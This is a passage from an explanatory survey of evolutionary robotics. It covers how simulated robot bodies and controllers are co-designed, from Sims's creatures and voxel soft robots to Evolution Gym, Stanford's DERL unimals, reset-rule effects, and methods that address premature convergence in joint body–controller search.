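The second creature's score uses the same formula with the distances swapped. A creature at distance 1 whose opponent is at distance 3 scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. A creature can therefore raise its score by getting closer to the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it. Testing every pair in a population of 300 would take 44,850 contests per generation. Sims got his most interesting results by matching every creature against the best one from the previous generation, which takes 299 contests if they all belong to one species.

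Some creatures covered the cube with their bodies, and one pinned its smaller opponent down. A crab-like creature walked well but carried on past the cube and over its opponent. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did, though a few used their light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. When Sims matched the best creatures from different runs, the winner knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.

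These creatures show that the same procedure can produce very different bodies, but they are not a fair sample of its results. Sims ran evolution many times and picked the most successful creatures from each run, and the population within a single run often became nearly uniform. Stanford's later unimals are similar, but they learn to move during their lifetimes.

### Grids of soft cells

Nearly twenty years later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, complained that evolved creatures were not obviously more complex or natural than Sims's. They suspected that rigid parts and unsuitable encodings were partly to blame, so they built soft robots from small cubes, or voxels, in a ten-by-ten-by-ten grid. Each cube could be empty or contain soft tissue, stiff tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. The muscles swelled and shrank in a preset rhythm, one kind expanding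 while the other contracted. The robots had no sensors or learned controller, so their gait depended entirely on the arrangement of materials.

The simplest way to encode such a body is to list the contents of every cube, which is called a direct encoding. Cheney and colleagues used five numbers per cube, or 5,000 for the whole robot. Mutation changes each cube independently, so any arrangement is possible in principle, but a large block of muscle can form only if many separate mutations put muscle in neighbouring cubes.

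Their alternative was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions that takes a cube's position and distance from the centre and returns its material. If the network returns muscle wherever sin(x) is positive and soft tissue elsewhere, the robot has stripes of muscle spaced along its length. A mutation that changes sin(x) to sin(2x) halves the width of every stripe at once. A bell-shaped function has equal values on either side of its centre, so it produces symmetrical bodies. The same network can also fill in a finer grid without any change, because it returns a material for any position.

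The search began with simple networks and gradually added functions and links, so large patches of one material, stripes and matching halves were easy to produce. A single cube of a different material in one corner was hard to produce because the network needed a function that affected only that corner.

Cheney and colleagues ran each encoding 35 times, evolving 30 robots for 1,000 generations in each run and scoring them by distance travelled. The network encoding did far better. Its robots had continuous patches of muscle that contracted together, and they galloped, inched along or pushed themselves forward with a large hind leg. The directly encoded robots looked like random mixtures of cubes and hardly improved.

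The comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding, because the two groups also used different search algorithms, and Cheney and colleagues partly credit the result to the gradual growth of the networks. The muscles also followed a fixed rhythm, so neighbouring muscles of opposite kinds always worked against each other, whereas a trained controller could give each muscle its own command.

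Robots made of one kind of muscle could only bounce or jump. Adding soft tissue and then a second kind of muscle made them significantly faster, but adding stiff tissue made no significant difference to their speed. Jumping, jittering and flapping robots evolved only when Cheney and colleagues penalised material, muscle or connections between cubes in the scoring.

### Grammars and buildable bodies

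Sims's graphs can describe bodies that make no physical sense. For instance, two blocks can start out overlapping, so his program tried to push them apart and gave a score of zero to creatures whose blocks still overlapped. Sims suggested that a future encoding might describe only creatures that people could build as real robots.

A grammar is one way to do this. It is a set of replacement rules, like the rules that say a sentence may consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A simple grammar for walking robots might have three:

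- A robot is a row of one or more segments.
- A segment is either a plain block or a block with two legs.
- A leg is a motor and a rod, followed by either a foot or another leg.

The program starts with the symbol "robot" and applies rules until only blocks, motors, rods and feet remain. A mutation changes the choice of rule at one step, for example by giving a plain segment legs. The mutated body still obeys the rules, so every rod has a motor and every leg ends in a foot, and the search spends no training time on a leg that cannot move.

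The same rules exclude good designs that their author did not think of. Under this grammar, the search can never produce a three-legged robot or a wheel. Whether the remaining robots can be built depends on how much the author knew about manufacturing. The three rules above do not limit weight or ensure that motors are strong enough.

Bhatia and colleagues cite two examples of the approach. RoboGrammar (2020) designs robots for particular kinds of terrain, and Merel van Diepen and Kristina Shea used a grammar to generate soft robots that move around in simulation.

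### Evolution Gym

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers usually wrote their own simulators and tested robots on a few simple tasks, such as walking on flat ground. Evolution Gym was meant to fix this. It has 32 tasks for two-dimensional robots made of rigid cells, soft cells and muscles that expand and contract either horizontally or vertically. A neural network controls the robot. It receives the positions of the cells' corners, the robot's motion and, depending on the task, information about the terrain or an object. It can set each muscle to between 0.6 and 1.6 times its normal length.

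Bhatia and colleagues concentrated on ten tasks. They rated three as easy: walking on flat ground, crossing a soft rope bridge and carrying a box. Climbing stairs, climbing between two walls and throwing a box were rated medium. The four hard tasks were crossing a pit of loose blocks, sliding a beam along a row of pegs, catching a spinning box (Catcher) and lifting a box out of a hole (Lifter).

The team compared three ways of searching for bodies. All three trained the controllers with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

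- A genetic algorithm kept the best robots in a population of 25 and filled the other places with mutated copies. The share it kept fell from 60 per cent towards zero over the run. Each cell of a copy had a 10 per cent chance of changing.
- Bayesian optimisation fitted a statistical model that predicts a robot's score from its layout, and used the model to choose which bodies to try next.
- The third method evolved pattern-producing networks of the kind Cheney and colleagues used.

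On a grid of 25 cells, a 10 per cent mutation rate changes 2.5 cells on average. A gripper made of six particular cells survives intact in about 53 per cent of copies. An improvement that requires two particular cells to change to particular materials at the same time appears in only about one copy in 1,600, assuming all alternative materials are equally likely. Improvements are therefore much easier to find when each single-cell change helps on its own.

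No method won every task, but the genetic algorithm did best overall, which surprised Bhatia and colleagues because it was so simple. Bayesian optimisation did poorly on most tasks. The pattern-producing networks generally did well at locomotion but badly at complex object manipulation. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the manipulation tasks need agile, irregular parts, which these networks rarely produce.

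This seems to contradict the result of Cheney and colleagues, where direct encoding failed badly, but two differences between the experiments probably explain it. With a direct encoding, evolution has to get only 25 cells right in Evolution Gym, compared with 1,000 in the experiment by Cheney and colleagues. Evolution Gym also trains a controller, which can coordinate muscles that are scattered around the body. So neither experiment shows that one encoding is better in general.

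### Evolved robots and human designs

The evolved bodies often had parts that worked as recognisable tools. Robots that carried a box had legs and a holder that kept the box from falling. Robots on the rope bridge evolved a large front foot that gripped the soft surface. In the Lifter task, a shape like a parallel gripper appeared under the robot, although such shapes were uncommon in the first generation.

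Bhatia and colleagues also designed some robots by hand, often modelled on animals, and trained their controllers with the same algorithm. In the three tasks they describe, at least one search method beat all the human designs, though an ordinary-looking hand-designed carrier did almost as well as the best evolved one. In the climbing task, none of the human designs got very far because the team could not find the right balance between gripping the walls and pushing upwards. The genetic algorithm produced a climber with leg-like parts, a long flat back that pressed against the wall and a hole in the middle of its body.

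This is a fairly weak test of human designers, because the team compared several designs made by intuition with the best of hundreds that the computer had trained and scored. A person who could also test hundreds of bodies might have found the climber's flat back. In the earlier experiment, Cheney and colleagues asked several scientists to design soft walkers by hand. None of these designs beat the evolved robots, but Cheney's team considered the sample too small to report as hard data.

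### The tasks that defeated the search

None of the three methods found a robot that succeeded in the hardest tasks. In the beam-sliding task, many human designs could not get into position under the beam. One evolved robot pushed the beam across several pegs, but Bhatia and colleagues judged this far from the best possible behaviour. In two other tasks from the full set, a jumping robot got stuck in a gap between platforms and a hurdling robot caught on a wide barrier.

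The failures at catching and lifting are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how well their own algorithms performed, so calling these tasks hard mostly restates that the algorithms did badly on them. They also don't explain the failures in detail. A low score could mean that the search never tried a suitable body, or that it tried one and 512,000 steps were too few to learn the task. A robot catching a spinning box may well need more practice than one walking on flat ground.

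For Lifter, the team had designed a nearly optimal robot by hand, and they enlarged the grid to five by seven cells so that it would fit. The encoding could therefore represent a suitable body, so any shortfall must come from the search or the training.

Later researchers have used the same tasks to test newer search methods. In *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on bodies that had scored well, then used it to propose new ones. They tested the method on eight Evolution Gym tasks and report that one version found good robots with less computation than competing methods on nearly every task. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the method eventually converges on the best possible designs, but this does not by itself establish how good the best robot will be after 750 attempts.

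*When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) compares a new method with the original genetic algorithm on seven tasks, including walking, climbing, carrying and pushing. It measures final scores and how quickly the new method matches the genetic algorithm's best score. It omits all four hard tasks from the original ten, so its results cannot show whether a newer search would succeed at catching or lifting.

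## The Stanford unimal experiment

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) asked whether bodies that evolve in harder environments also learn new tasks more easily. Their method, Deep Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (DERL), uses an outer loop of evolution to change the bodies and an inner loop of reinforcement learning to train a controller for each one. Every body trained for 5 million steps, about ten times as many as in Evolution Gym. Longer training makes a search less likely to discard a good body.

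Earlier researchers had reduced the computation needed for training. Some allowed only a narrow range of bodies, or used controllers with at most 100 adjustable numbers. Others predicted a body's score without training a controller for it, or passed a parent's trained controller on to its offspring. Gupta and colleagues used none of these shortcuts. Their controllers have about 250,000 adjustable numbers, which start from random values in every new body.

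### Heads and limbs

The team named its simulated animals unimals, short for "universal animals". Each has a spherical head with a radius of 10 centimetres and up to ten cylindrical limbs, which are 20, 30 or 40 centimetres long. A limb can attach to the head or to the middle or end of another limb. One or two motorised hinges connect it, so it can swing but not twist around its own length.

In Sims's graphs one node could produce eight legs, whereas this encoding describes the limbs directly and enforces left-right symmetry. When limbs grow as a pair, any later mutation changes both. This keeps the centre of mass on the body's midline, which makes sideways balance easier to learn.

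Each property comes from a short list, such as six densities or four motor gear ratios. Short lists keep the search from spending training time on bodies that hardly differ, such as two with limbs of 10 and 11 centimetres. Even so, Gupta and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹⁸ possible bodies with fewer than ten limbs. One run of evolution tries about 4,000 bodies, or about one in every 250 trillion.

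The team capped bodies at ten limbs to reduce computing time. Every extra limb adds joints to control, and the team wanted controllers to finish most of their learning within 5 million steps. Two later systems, *BodyGen* (2025) and *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), allow up to 29 parts in some of their tasks.

There are three classes of mutation:

- Adding or removing limbs. A mutation can add one limb or a symmetrical pair, or remove limbs that have nothing attached to their far ends.
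- Changing the limbs themselves. A mutation can alter the length of one limb or pair, or the density of all the limbs at once.
- Changing the joints. A mutation can alter the directions in which a limb swings, how far it swings, and the gear ratio of its motors.

Suppose a unimal drags itself with a pair of short front limbs. One mutation could lengthen both, the next could add a pair of hind limbs, and a third could let the front limbs swing sideways as well as forwards. When a mutation adds a limb, the program runs a short simulation and discards the mutation if the limb collides with the rest of the body.

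### Tournaments of four

A run starts with 576 random bodies, no two of which have the same arrangement of limbs. The program trains a controller for each one, and the average reward over roughly the last 100,000 steps becomes the body's fitness. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw four unimals at random from the population.
2. Copy the body of the fittest one and apply a mutation.
3. Give the copy a random controller and train it for 5 million steps.
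4. Add this child to the population and delete the oldest member.

The child inherits only its parent's body, not what the parent learned about using it, so it has to learn to move from scratch. In the notation used earlier, the cycle searches over m, and each training run is an attempt to find c*(m).

Small tournaments give mediocre bodies a chance to reproduce. The fittest unimal in the population wins whenever the program draws it, but a weaker one can win if the other three are weaker still. In about 41 per cent of tournaments (0.8⁴), all four unimals, and therefore the parent, come from outside the best fifth of the population, whereas Sims took every parent from the best fifth.

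Deleting the oldest member instead of the weakest also protects the search from lucky scores. Each body is trained only once, so a poor body occasionally gets a high score by chance. If the program deleted the weakest, that body could stay and produce offspring for a long time. Under the age rule, it stays only until 576 newer bodies have arrived. It enters about four tournaments on average before then, and its design survives only if its children also score well.

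In a typical run, 15 to 20 of the 576 original lineages survived to the end. A founder's starting fitness did not predict how many descendants it had, because some lineages started badly and then accumulated useful mutations. The final populations included two-legged, three-legged and four-legged unimals, with and without arms.

The arrangement is also efficient, because as soon as one body finishes training, its processors start on the next tournament. Under the usual method, every member of a generation has to finish training before any can reproduce. The team trained 288 bodies at a time on 1,152 processors, four for each body. A run trained 4,000 bodies and took less than 16 hours. That is about 14 rounds of training, so each body took an average of 70 minutes or less. Each body trained for 5 million steps, so a run totalled 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, about 52 times as many as the largest Evolution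 Gym search. Gupta and colleagues did three runs in each of three environments, for a total of about 36,000 bodies.

### Flat ground, obstacles and a box

In the simplest environment, a unimal has to get as far as it can across flat ground. In the second, flat ground alternates with obstacles four to eight metres long: hills, rubble, and flights of four steps up and four steps down. Each step is 20 centimetres high, the length of the shortest limb. The program generates a new course for every episode, so a controller cannot memorise one. The third environment has the same obstacles, but the unimal has to find its way to a small box and push it to a target.

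On flat ground and on the obstacle course, the reward at each step is

r = v − 0.001‖a‖²

Here v is the unimal's forward speed, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its motor commands. Suppose a unimal with 16 motors, which is about the average, runs at 2 metres per second with every command set to 1. Its reward is 2 − 0.016, or 1.984, so the penalty for effort reduces the reward by less than 1 per cent. In the box task, the unimal earns reward by getting closer to the box and by moving the box closer to the target, with a bonus of 10 for reaching each. The same penalty for effort applies.

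This penalty affects only what the controller learns. The program picks the winner of a tournament by comparing the unimals' progress, without counting the penalty.

The controller receives joint angles, touch signals and readings of the head's motion. On the obstacle course it also receives a map of ground heights from one metre behind the unimal to four metres ahead. It gets the position of the box directly from the simulator. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to work out the shape of the ground from camera images and would need a way to search for the box.

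Over a run, the average fitness of the population roughly tripled on flat ground and on the obstacle course, and doubled in the box task. The environments also produced different bodies. Many flat-ground unimals had widely spaced limbs with room to swing. Some moved like lizards, while others kept falling forward and caught themselves on a single limb attached to the head. On the obstacle course, bodies were longer and lower, and often had a symmetrical pair of limbs instead of the single one. The box task produced arms that reached forward like pincers. Gupta had thought that the unimals might come to resemble real animals, but in Science News Explores' *Virtual critters evolve bodies that help them learn*, he said that "not even a single one" looked as he expected.

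### Eight new tasks

Higher fitness shows that evolution found bodies suited to one task. Gupta and colleagues were more interested in whether a body makes other tasks easier to learn, a property they call morphological intelligence. They measured it by giving a body a new controller and recording how well and how fast the controller learned tasks the body did not evolve for.

They first chose the bodies. From each environment, they took the three best unimals in every surviving line, which gave them between 135 and 180. They trained these five more times with new random starting values, so that a body could not qualify through one lucky run. The ten best from each environment then went on to eight new tasks:

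- Four tasks test agility. The unimal has to run back and forth between two points ten metres apart, reach a random point, get past 50 obstacles, or visit as many one-metre squares as possible.
- Two test stability. In one the unimal has to get out of a bowl surrounded by bumps, and in the other it runs along a 10-degree slope.
- Two test manipulation, with a box to push along a slope and a ball to move to a target.

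Each body learned each task from scratch five times, which gave 50 trained controllers per task for every environment.

Bodies that evolved with obstacles and a box did better than flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies that evolved with obstacles but no box did better than flat-ground bodies on five of the six agility and stability tasks, and about as well on the two manipulation tasks. When the team repeated the experiment with only 1 million training steps, the differences grew, and both groups from the harder environments did significantly better than the flat-ground group on every task.

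All the controllers had the same type of network and the same learning settings, and all started from random weights, so no group had a head start in skill. This is a strength of the design because the differences between the groups must then come from the bodies, or from how well those bodies suit this particular way of learning.

Gupta and colleagues report 50 results for each bar in their charts, but these come from ten bodies trained five times each, and the ten bodies come from only three runs of evolution. Training the same body repeatedly reveals much more about that body than about the environment that produced it.

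It is also unclear whether the harder environments helped because they were complex or because they resembled the tests. Bodies evolved on flat ground only had to run in a straight line, while those from the box task had to turn towards targets in different places, climb over things and push an object. Most of the eight tests require at least one of these abilities. Science News Explores gives the example of a unimal with hands, which could push the ball with them, whereas flat-ground unimals had never needed hands. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to evolve bodies in an equally demanding environment that has little in common with the tests, such as one where they must climb a rope.

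*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) uses the term "morphological intelligence" for a different quantity, the "learning delta", which is a robot's speed after learning minus its speed before. A robot that improves from 1 to 3 has a delta of 2, while one that improves from 2.5 to 4 ends up faster but has a delta of only 1.5. The delta measures learning on the task on which the robots evolved, not on new tasks.

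*Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), which uses the learning delta, supplies a useful control. One set of experiments let both bodies and controllers evolve, and another let only the controllers evolve while the bodies stayed as they were at the start. With fixed bodies, the gain from learning barely grew over the generations. With evolving bodies, it was about 1,300 to 1,900 per cent higher, depending on whether offspring inherited what their parents had learned. This result, from a system unrelated to the unimals, supports the view that changes in the body can make learning more productive.

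### Learning the same task sooner

In the 1890s, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a way for natural selection to turn learned behaviour into instinct. Suppose young animals have to learn to walk, and predators eat the slowest learners. Any inherited change that makes walking easier to learn will spread, and after many generations the animals may walk almost from birth. Offspring inherit only the genetic change, whereas in the older Lamarckian theory parents pass on acquired skills directly.

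*How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) describes Hinton and Nowlan's simple 1987 computer model of the effect. Each individual was a string of settings, and only one combination gave any advantage, so evolution did no better than random guessing. Hinton and Nowlan then let individuals change some of their settings at random during their lifetimes. Those born close to the right combination were more likely to find it, so selection favoured them and evolution could fix the correct settings one after another.

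The unimals' inherited changes are in their bodies. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of these changes using a fixed fitness level that only the best quarter of the starting population had reached. They traced the ancestors of the 100 best final unimals and counted how many training steps each generation needed to reach that level. The number fell quickly in all three environments, and the average halved within ten generations. In one lineage that evolved on flat ground, the eighth generation scored twice as high as the first and reached the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time.

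Gupta and colleagues described this as the first demonstration of a morphological Baldwin effect in their February 2021 preprint. In the journal version, published in October, they dropped that description and credited an earlier effect to Kriegman and colleagues, who evolved soft robots whose bodies changed during their lifetimes. Those changes followed a fixed path that experience could not alter, and the robots inherited their controllers' settings. Unimals, by contrast, learn from experience and inherit no controller settings. According to Stanford HAI, Ganguli believed the study was the first simulation in which changing the body alone sped up learning within a lifetime.

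Gupta and colleagues also call their result a stronger form of the effect, because a unimal's descendants learn earlier even though tournaments depend only on performance at the end of training.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a body that performs better throughout its training will reach a fixed bar sooner. Suppose the reward rises during training as

R(t) = A(1 − e^(−t/T))

where t is the number of training steps, A is the level that the unimal eventually approaches, and T determines how quickly it approaches it. Let T be 1.5 million steps. After 5 million steps, a first-generation unimal has reached 0.96A. Now give a descendant the same T but twice the final level. It reaches 0.96A after 0.99 million steps, which is a fifth of the time. So a learning curve that simply doubled in height, with no change in T, would produce the figures for that flat-ground line.

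The result still fits the definition of a morphological Baldwin effect, since the later unimals learn sooner what their ancestors learned late. But the measure does not distinguish bodies that approach their own performance limit faster from bodies that have a higher limit. Gupta and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that some physical property improves both early learning and final performance, so selecting for one also improves the other.

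### Energy and balance

Gupta and colleagues are referring to a body's ability to make use of physics, as the passive walkers do. If a unimal stays upright by itself and its limbs swing in a useful way, the controller has less to learn. They looked for two signs of this ability, low energy use and passive stability.

For energy, they defined the cost of work:

cost of work = E/(Mgr)

E is the sum of the sizes of all the joint torques, M is the unimal's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the reward it earned. The formula adapts the cost of transport, the measure behind the comparison of Asimo with the Cornell biped, by replacing distance with reward. E is an "energy" only in a loose sense, because a motor that applies torque to a joint without moving it adds to E but does no mechanical work.

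The cost of work fell over the generations in all three environments, although energy use played no part in selection. Total mass rose, so the unimals had not saved energy by becoming lighter. Within each generation, unimals with a lower cost of work performed better and learned faster. In the eight-task experiment, bodies from the box environment had a lower cost of work than bodies from flat ground.

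Part of this pattern follows from the formula, which divides by both reward and mass. If two unimals have the same mass and use the same torque, but one earns twice the reward, its cost of work is half as large. Fitter unimals would therefore tend to have a lower cost of work even if saving effort did not help them. A heavier unimal also scores as more efficient unless its torques rise in proportion to its mass. A cleaner test would compare unimals of similar mass and final reward to see whether those that used less torque had learned sooner.

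Reinforcement learning also penalised large motor commands, though the tournaments did not, so every controller was trained partly to save effort. This pressure was weak, with a weight of 0.001, and it was the same in every generation, so it probably does not explain the downward trend.

The second sign is passive stability. A unimal counts as passively stable if its head is still above half its original height after 400 simulation steps in the middle of the arena with its motors off. The share of stable bodies rose over time in all three environments and was higher in the two with obstacles. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a unimal in a harder environment has more to learn in the same 5 million steps, so it gains more from a body that does not need constant correction.

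All of this evidence is correlational. Stability and learning speed both improved over the generations, but so would anything else that evolution favoured, and the team never changed one property while keeping the others the same. One way to do this would be to widen the stance of half the unimals in a population and check whether that half learned faster. Gupta and colleagues write only that energy efficiency and stability "may be" principles that "partially underpin" the two effects.

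### When a fall ends the episode

The rules of the simulation could also explain the rise in stability. A training episode ends as soon as the unimal's head drops below half its original height, the same threshold used in the stability test. A unimal that topples when its motors are off will also topple at the start of an episode unless its controller learns to prevent it. When it falls, it loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. The rule therefore gives stable bodies an advantage from the first episode, in every environment.

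Gupta and colleagues introduced the rule because without it nearly all the unimals would immediately fall down and wriggle along like snakes. They considered it essential for getting a variety of gaits. The rule is reasonable for a study of walking, but wriggling is also a way to cross flat ground, and passive stability hardly matters for it.

Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, tested how much depends on such a rule. They took 100 unimals that DERL had evolved and trained new controllers for them to walk forward on flat ground under three different rules. Under the first, an episode ended when the head dropped below 20 per cent of its starting height. Under the second, the threshold was 50 per cent, and under the third, falls did not end the episode. They did three training runs for each unimal under each rule, which produced 900 controllers, and scored them in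 the same way. The table gives the average reward per step, which is close to the speed in metres per second.

| Where the bodies evolved | Cutoff at 20% | Cutoff at 50% | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground (41 bodies) | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| Obstacles (37 bodies) | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| Obstacles and a box (22 bodies) | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 |

The bodies from the box environment have the highest average under every rule, even though the flat-ground bodies evolved for this task. This result, from a separate team with its own training code, fits the original finding that harder environments produce better bodies.

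Of the other two groups, flat-ground bodies do better when falls end the episode, but obstacle-course bodies do much better when they do not. With no cutoff, flat-ground bodies earned an average of 45 per cent less reward than with the 20 per cent cutoff, while obstacle-course bodies earned only 16 per cent less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because flat-ground bodies rarely had to recover from awkward positions while evolving. They describe their results as consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

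Some bodies score low under the 50 per cent cutoff for a more trivial reason. Every episode starts with a short drop to the floor, and these bodies cross the cutoff during the drop. This happened in 31 of the 111 runs with obstacle-course bodies and accounts for most of the score those bodies lost under the cutoff.

The choice of rule matters even more for individual bodies. Qiu and colleagues ranked all 100 by reward, once under the 50 per cent cutoff and once under no cutoff. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They would have expected about 0.89 if the rankings had differed only because of random variation between training runs. The bodies a search identifies as best are therefore best under a particular way of training, and a search with another rule might have kept different ones.

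They also found that DERL's own rule subtracts 20 centimetres from the starting height before halving it. For the 25 shortest of the 100 bodies, this puts the cutoff at 5 centimetres. The head has a radius of 10 centimetres, so its centre stays above the cutoff even when the head lies on the floor, and these unimals could not fall by DERL's definition. If the stability test subtracted the same 20 centimetres, they would also have passed it however badly they balanced.

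The retraining covers only one task, and the effect may be specific to rules about height. When Qiu and colleagues ended episodes as soon as the torso touched the ground, most of the bodies sensitive to this rule had not been sensitive to the height cutoff.

### Relearning every task

The unimals in the eight-task experiment learned each task from scratch. A unimal that had learned to cross hills received a random controller before it started on the slope, and it had up to 5 million steps to learn again. The experiment therefore measures how easy a body is to train, not how well a skill transfers. A test of transfer would put a controller trained on flat ground on a slope, without further training, and check whether the unimal stayed on its feet. Later researchers have used the unimals for a different purpose, training one controller to operate 100 of them, as in *RecMorph* (2026).

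A body that is easy to train saves its builders time in the laboratory, where they can let it fall over thousands of times, but a robot at work has to cope with an unfamiliar slope on the first attempt.

Gupta and colleagues also did not measure harm. The environments contained hills, steps, obstacles, a box and a ball, but no people and nothing that could break. The rewards were based on speed, distance to a target and ground covered. A unimal that hit an obstacle lost only time and speed, and the study did not record how hard unimals hit things. The results bear on Bongard's claim about smart machines, at least on how easily they learn, but the study produced no data on their safety.

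## Why joint search over body and controller stalls, and the algorithms meant to fix it

Training a new controller for every body, as in the unimal experiment, takes a lot of computation, so many searches let each new body inherit its parent's controller. These searches often settle early on one type of body and then improve very little, a problem researchers call premature convergence.

Suppose a four-legged robot scores 10, and a mutation lengthens its shins. The child scores only 6 because the parent's controller pushes too weakly to swing the longer legs forward. After retraining, the child would score 13. Let m be the parent's body, m′ the child's body and c the parent's controller. Let R be the score, and c*(m) the controller trained for body m. The search discards the longer shins because it compares R(m, c) = 10 with R(m′, c) = 6, when it should compare R(m, c*(m)) = 10 with R(m′,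 c*(m′)) = 13.

Waiting before comparing the child with its parent would help, but the parent's controller can also improve in the meantime. If controller mutations add 0.5 to the child's score in each generation and 0.1 to the parent's, the child catches up after ten generations, when both score 11. A search that removes low scorers in every generation will probably have deleted the child by then.

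Mutations to the controller tend to do less damage than mutations to the body. In 2016, Nick Cheney, Bongard and two colleagues reported that evolutionary searches had more trouble improving bodies than controllers. They compared the body to a translator between the controller and the outside world. A small change to the controller alters some of its commands, but a change to the body can alter what all of them do.

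### Giving new bodies time

The same four researchers then tried a remedy called "morphological innovation protection" in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017). Their program gives each robot a morphological age, the number of generations since its body last changed. It removes a robot only if another scores higher and is no older by this measure.

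In the example, the parent may have had the same body for 200 generations, so it cannot eliminate a child of age 0. If the child's line reaches 11 after 30 generations, it is younger and better than the parent, so the program removes the parent. If the child's line is still at 7 when another body of age 20 reaches 9, the child's line dies out. The time needed for retraining varies from one robot to another, and nobody has to set it in advance.

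The team tested this on soft robots in a five-by-five-by-five grid. One pattern-producing network laid out each robot's tissue, and another set the timing of its muscles. Each mutation changed only one of the two networks. Averaged over 30 runs, the best robots travelled 32.0 voxel lengths with protection, about 47 per cent further than the 21.7 they travelled without it. In earlier trials without protection, varying the share of mutations that affected the body from 1 to 99 per cent had made no significant difference.

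This result fits the explanation that new bodies need time, but Cheney and colleagues caution that the higher scores alone don't prove it, because protection also keeps the population more varied.

### A map of 1.3 million bodies

A controller that never changes cannot become specialised to one body. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, used this fact to study why joint search stalls in Evolution Gym. In one set of runs, a small neural network controlled the muscle cells and evolved along with the body. In the other, a fixed controller with no sensors switched every muscle between full expansion and full contraction in a set rhythm. They ran each version ten times in four settings: flat ground and a soft bridge, each with body grids of five by five and seven by seven cells.

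The fixed rhythm produced better robots in all four settings. This may be only because the rhythm suits walking, so Mertan and Cheney took the bodies that had evolved with it and evolved a neural network for each one from scratch. In three of the four settings, these robots beat the ones whose bodies and networks had evolved together. The joint search had therefore missed better bodies for a neural network. Retraining the networks of the jointly evolved robots made no significant difference, which suggests that their bodies limited their performance.

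A fixed rhythm is no use for tasks that require a robot to respond to its surroundings, but results with one show that the search over bodies works once the controller stops changing. According to Mertan and Cheney, the 2016 study found something similar, since premature convergence disappeared when the researchers narrowed the range of controllers.

Measuring how much a joint search misses requires knowing how well every possible body could perform. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) shrank the grid to three by three cells, which leaves 1,305,840 usable bodies, and evolved a controller for each one. They used each body's best score as an estimate of its potential.

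Mertan and Cheney then ran three joint searches on the same set of bodies, 100 times each for 10,000 generations. Age-fitness Pareto optimisation shields young lineages from competition with older, better-trained ones and adds a random new robot in every generation. MAP-Elites keeps the best robot for each combination of muscle cells and passive cells. The third method protects new bodies. They counted a body as near-optimal if it scored in the top 30 per cent of the range between the worst and the best, and 308 bodies met that threshold.

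| Search method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one cell away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Many runs stopped at a body that changing a single cell would have improved. All three methods scored newly changed bodies too low and regularly discarded bodies with more potential than the ones they kept. A search over bodies alone, using the potential scores from the map, consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. The space of bodies was therefore fairly easy to search when the program had the right scores.

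Among the bodies with the highest potential, the ranking after a little controller training had almost no correlation with the final ranking, so a search that selects between them at that stage chooses almost at random.

Protection did no better here than the other methods, although one of its runs found the best robot of all. Mertan and Cheney suggest that their version may differ too much from the original for a fair comparison. The map is also imperfect, because the joint searches found better controllers than the mapping had for 94,201 of the bodies, about 7 per cent. In a robot of at most nine cells, one mutation also changes a large part of the body, though Mertan and Cheney cite earlier studies in which larger robots were fragile too.

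### One policy that builds the body and moves it

Reinforcement learning can also design the body, as David Ha explored in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2019). Two later systems, Transform2Act (2022) and BodyGen (2025), use it to build a body limb by limb. Each episode starts with a simple body, and a design network adds or removes limbs and sets properties such as their length. A control network then moves the finished robot for the rest of the episode.

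Wang and colleagues write the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise as

J = E[ Σ (design steps) γᵗ rₜ + Σ (control steps) γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over episodes. The algorithm adjusts both networks to increase J. If robots with long shins tend to earn more reward, the design choices that produce long shins become more likely.

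The saving comes from using one control network for all the bodies, so what it learns on one can help with the next. In Transform2Act, both networks pass signals between neighbouring limbs. BodyGen uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, and gives them information about each limb's place in the body. Two more recent methods build on BodyGen and use it as a baseline.

But the algorithm treats the control network as fixed when it updates the design network. If the control network has had little training on long shins, the first long-shinned robots score 6, and the update makes the design choices that led to them less likely. This is a milder form of the original problem, because the design network chooses at random among possible edits and may produce long shins again later.

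### Allowing for the controller's response

*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how the controller would adapt to a change in the body. The method treats co-design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds, with the design network as leader and the control network as follower.

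An invented example shows how the correction works. Let m be the length of a robot's shins and c the force of each push, and suppose the reward is

R(m, c) = 4m − (c − 2m)²

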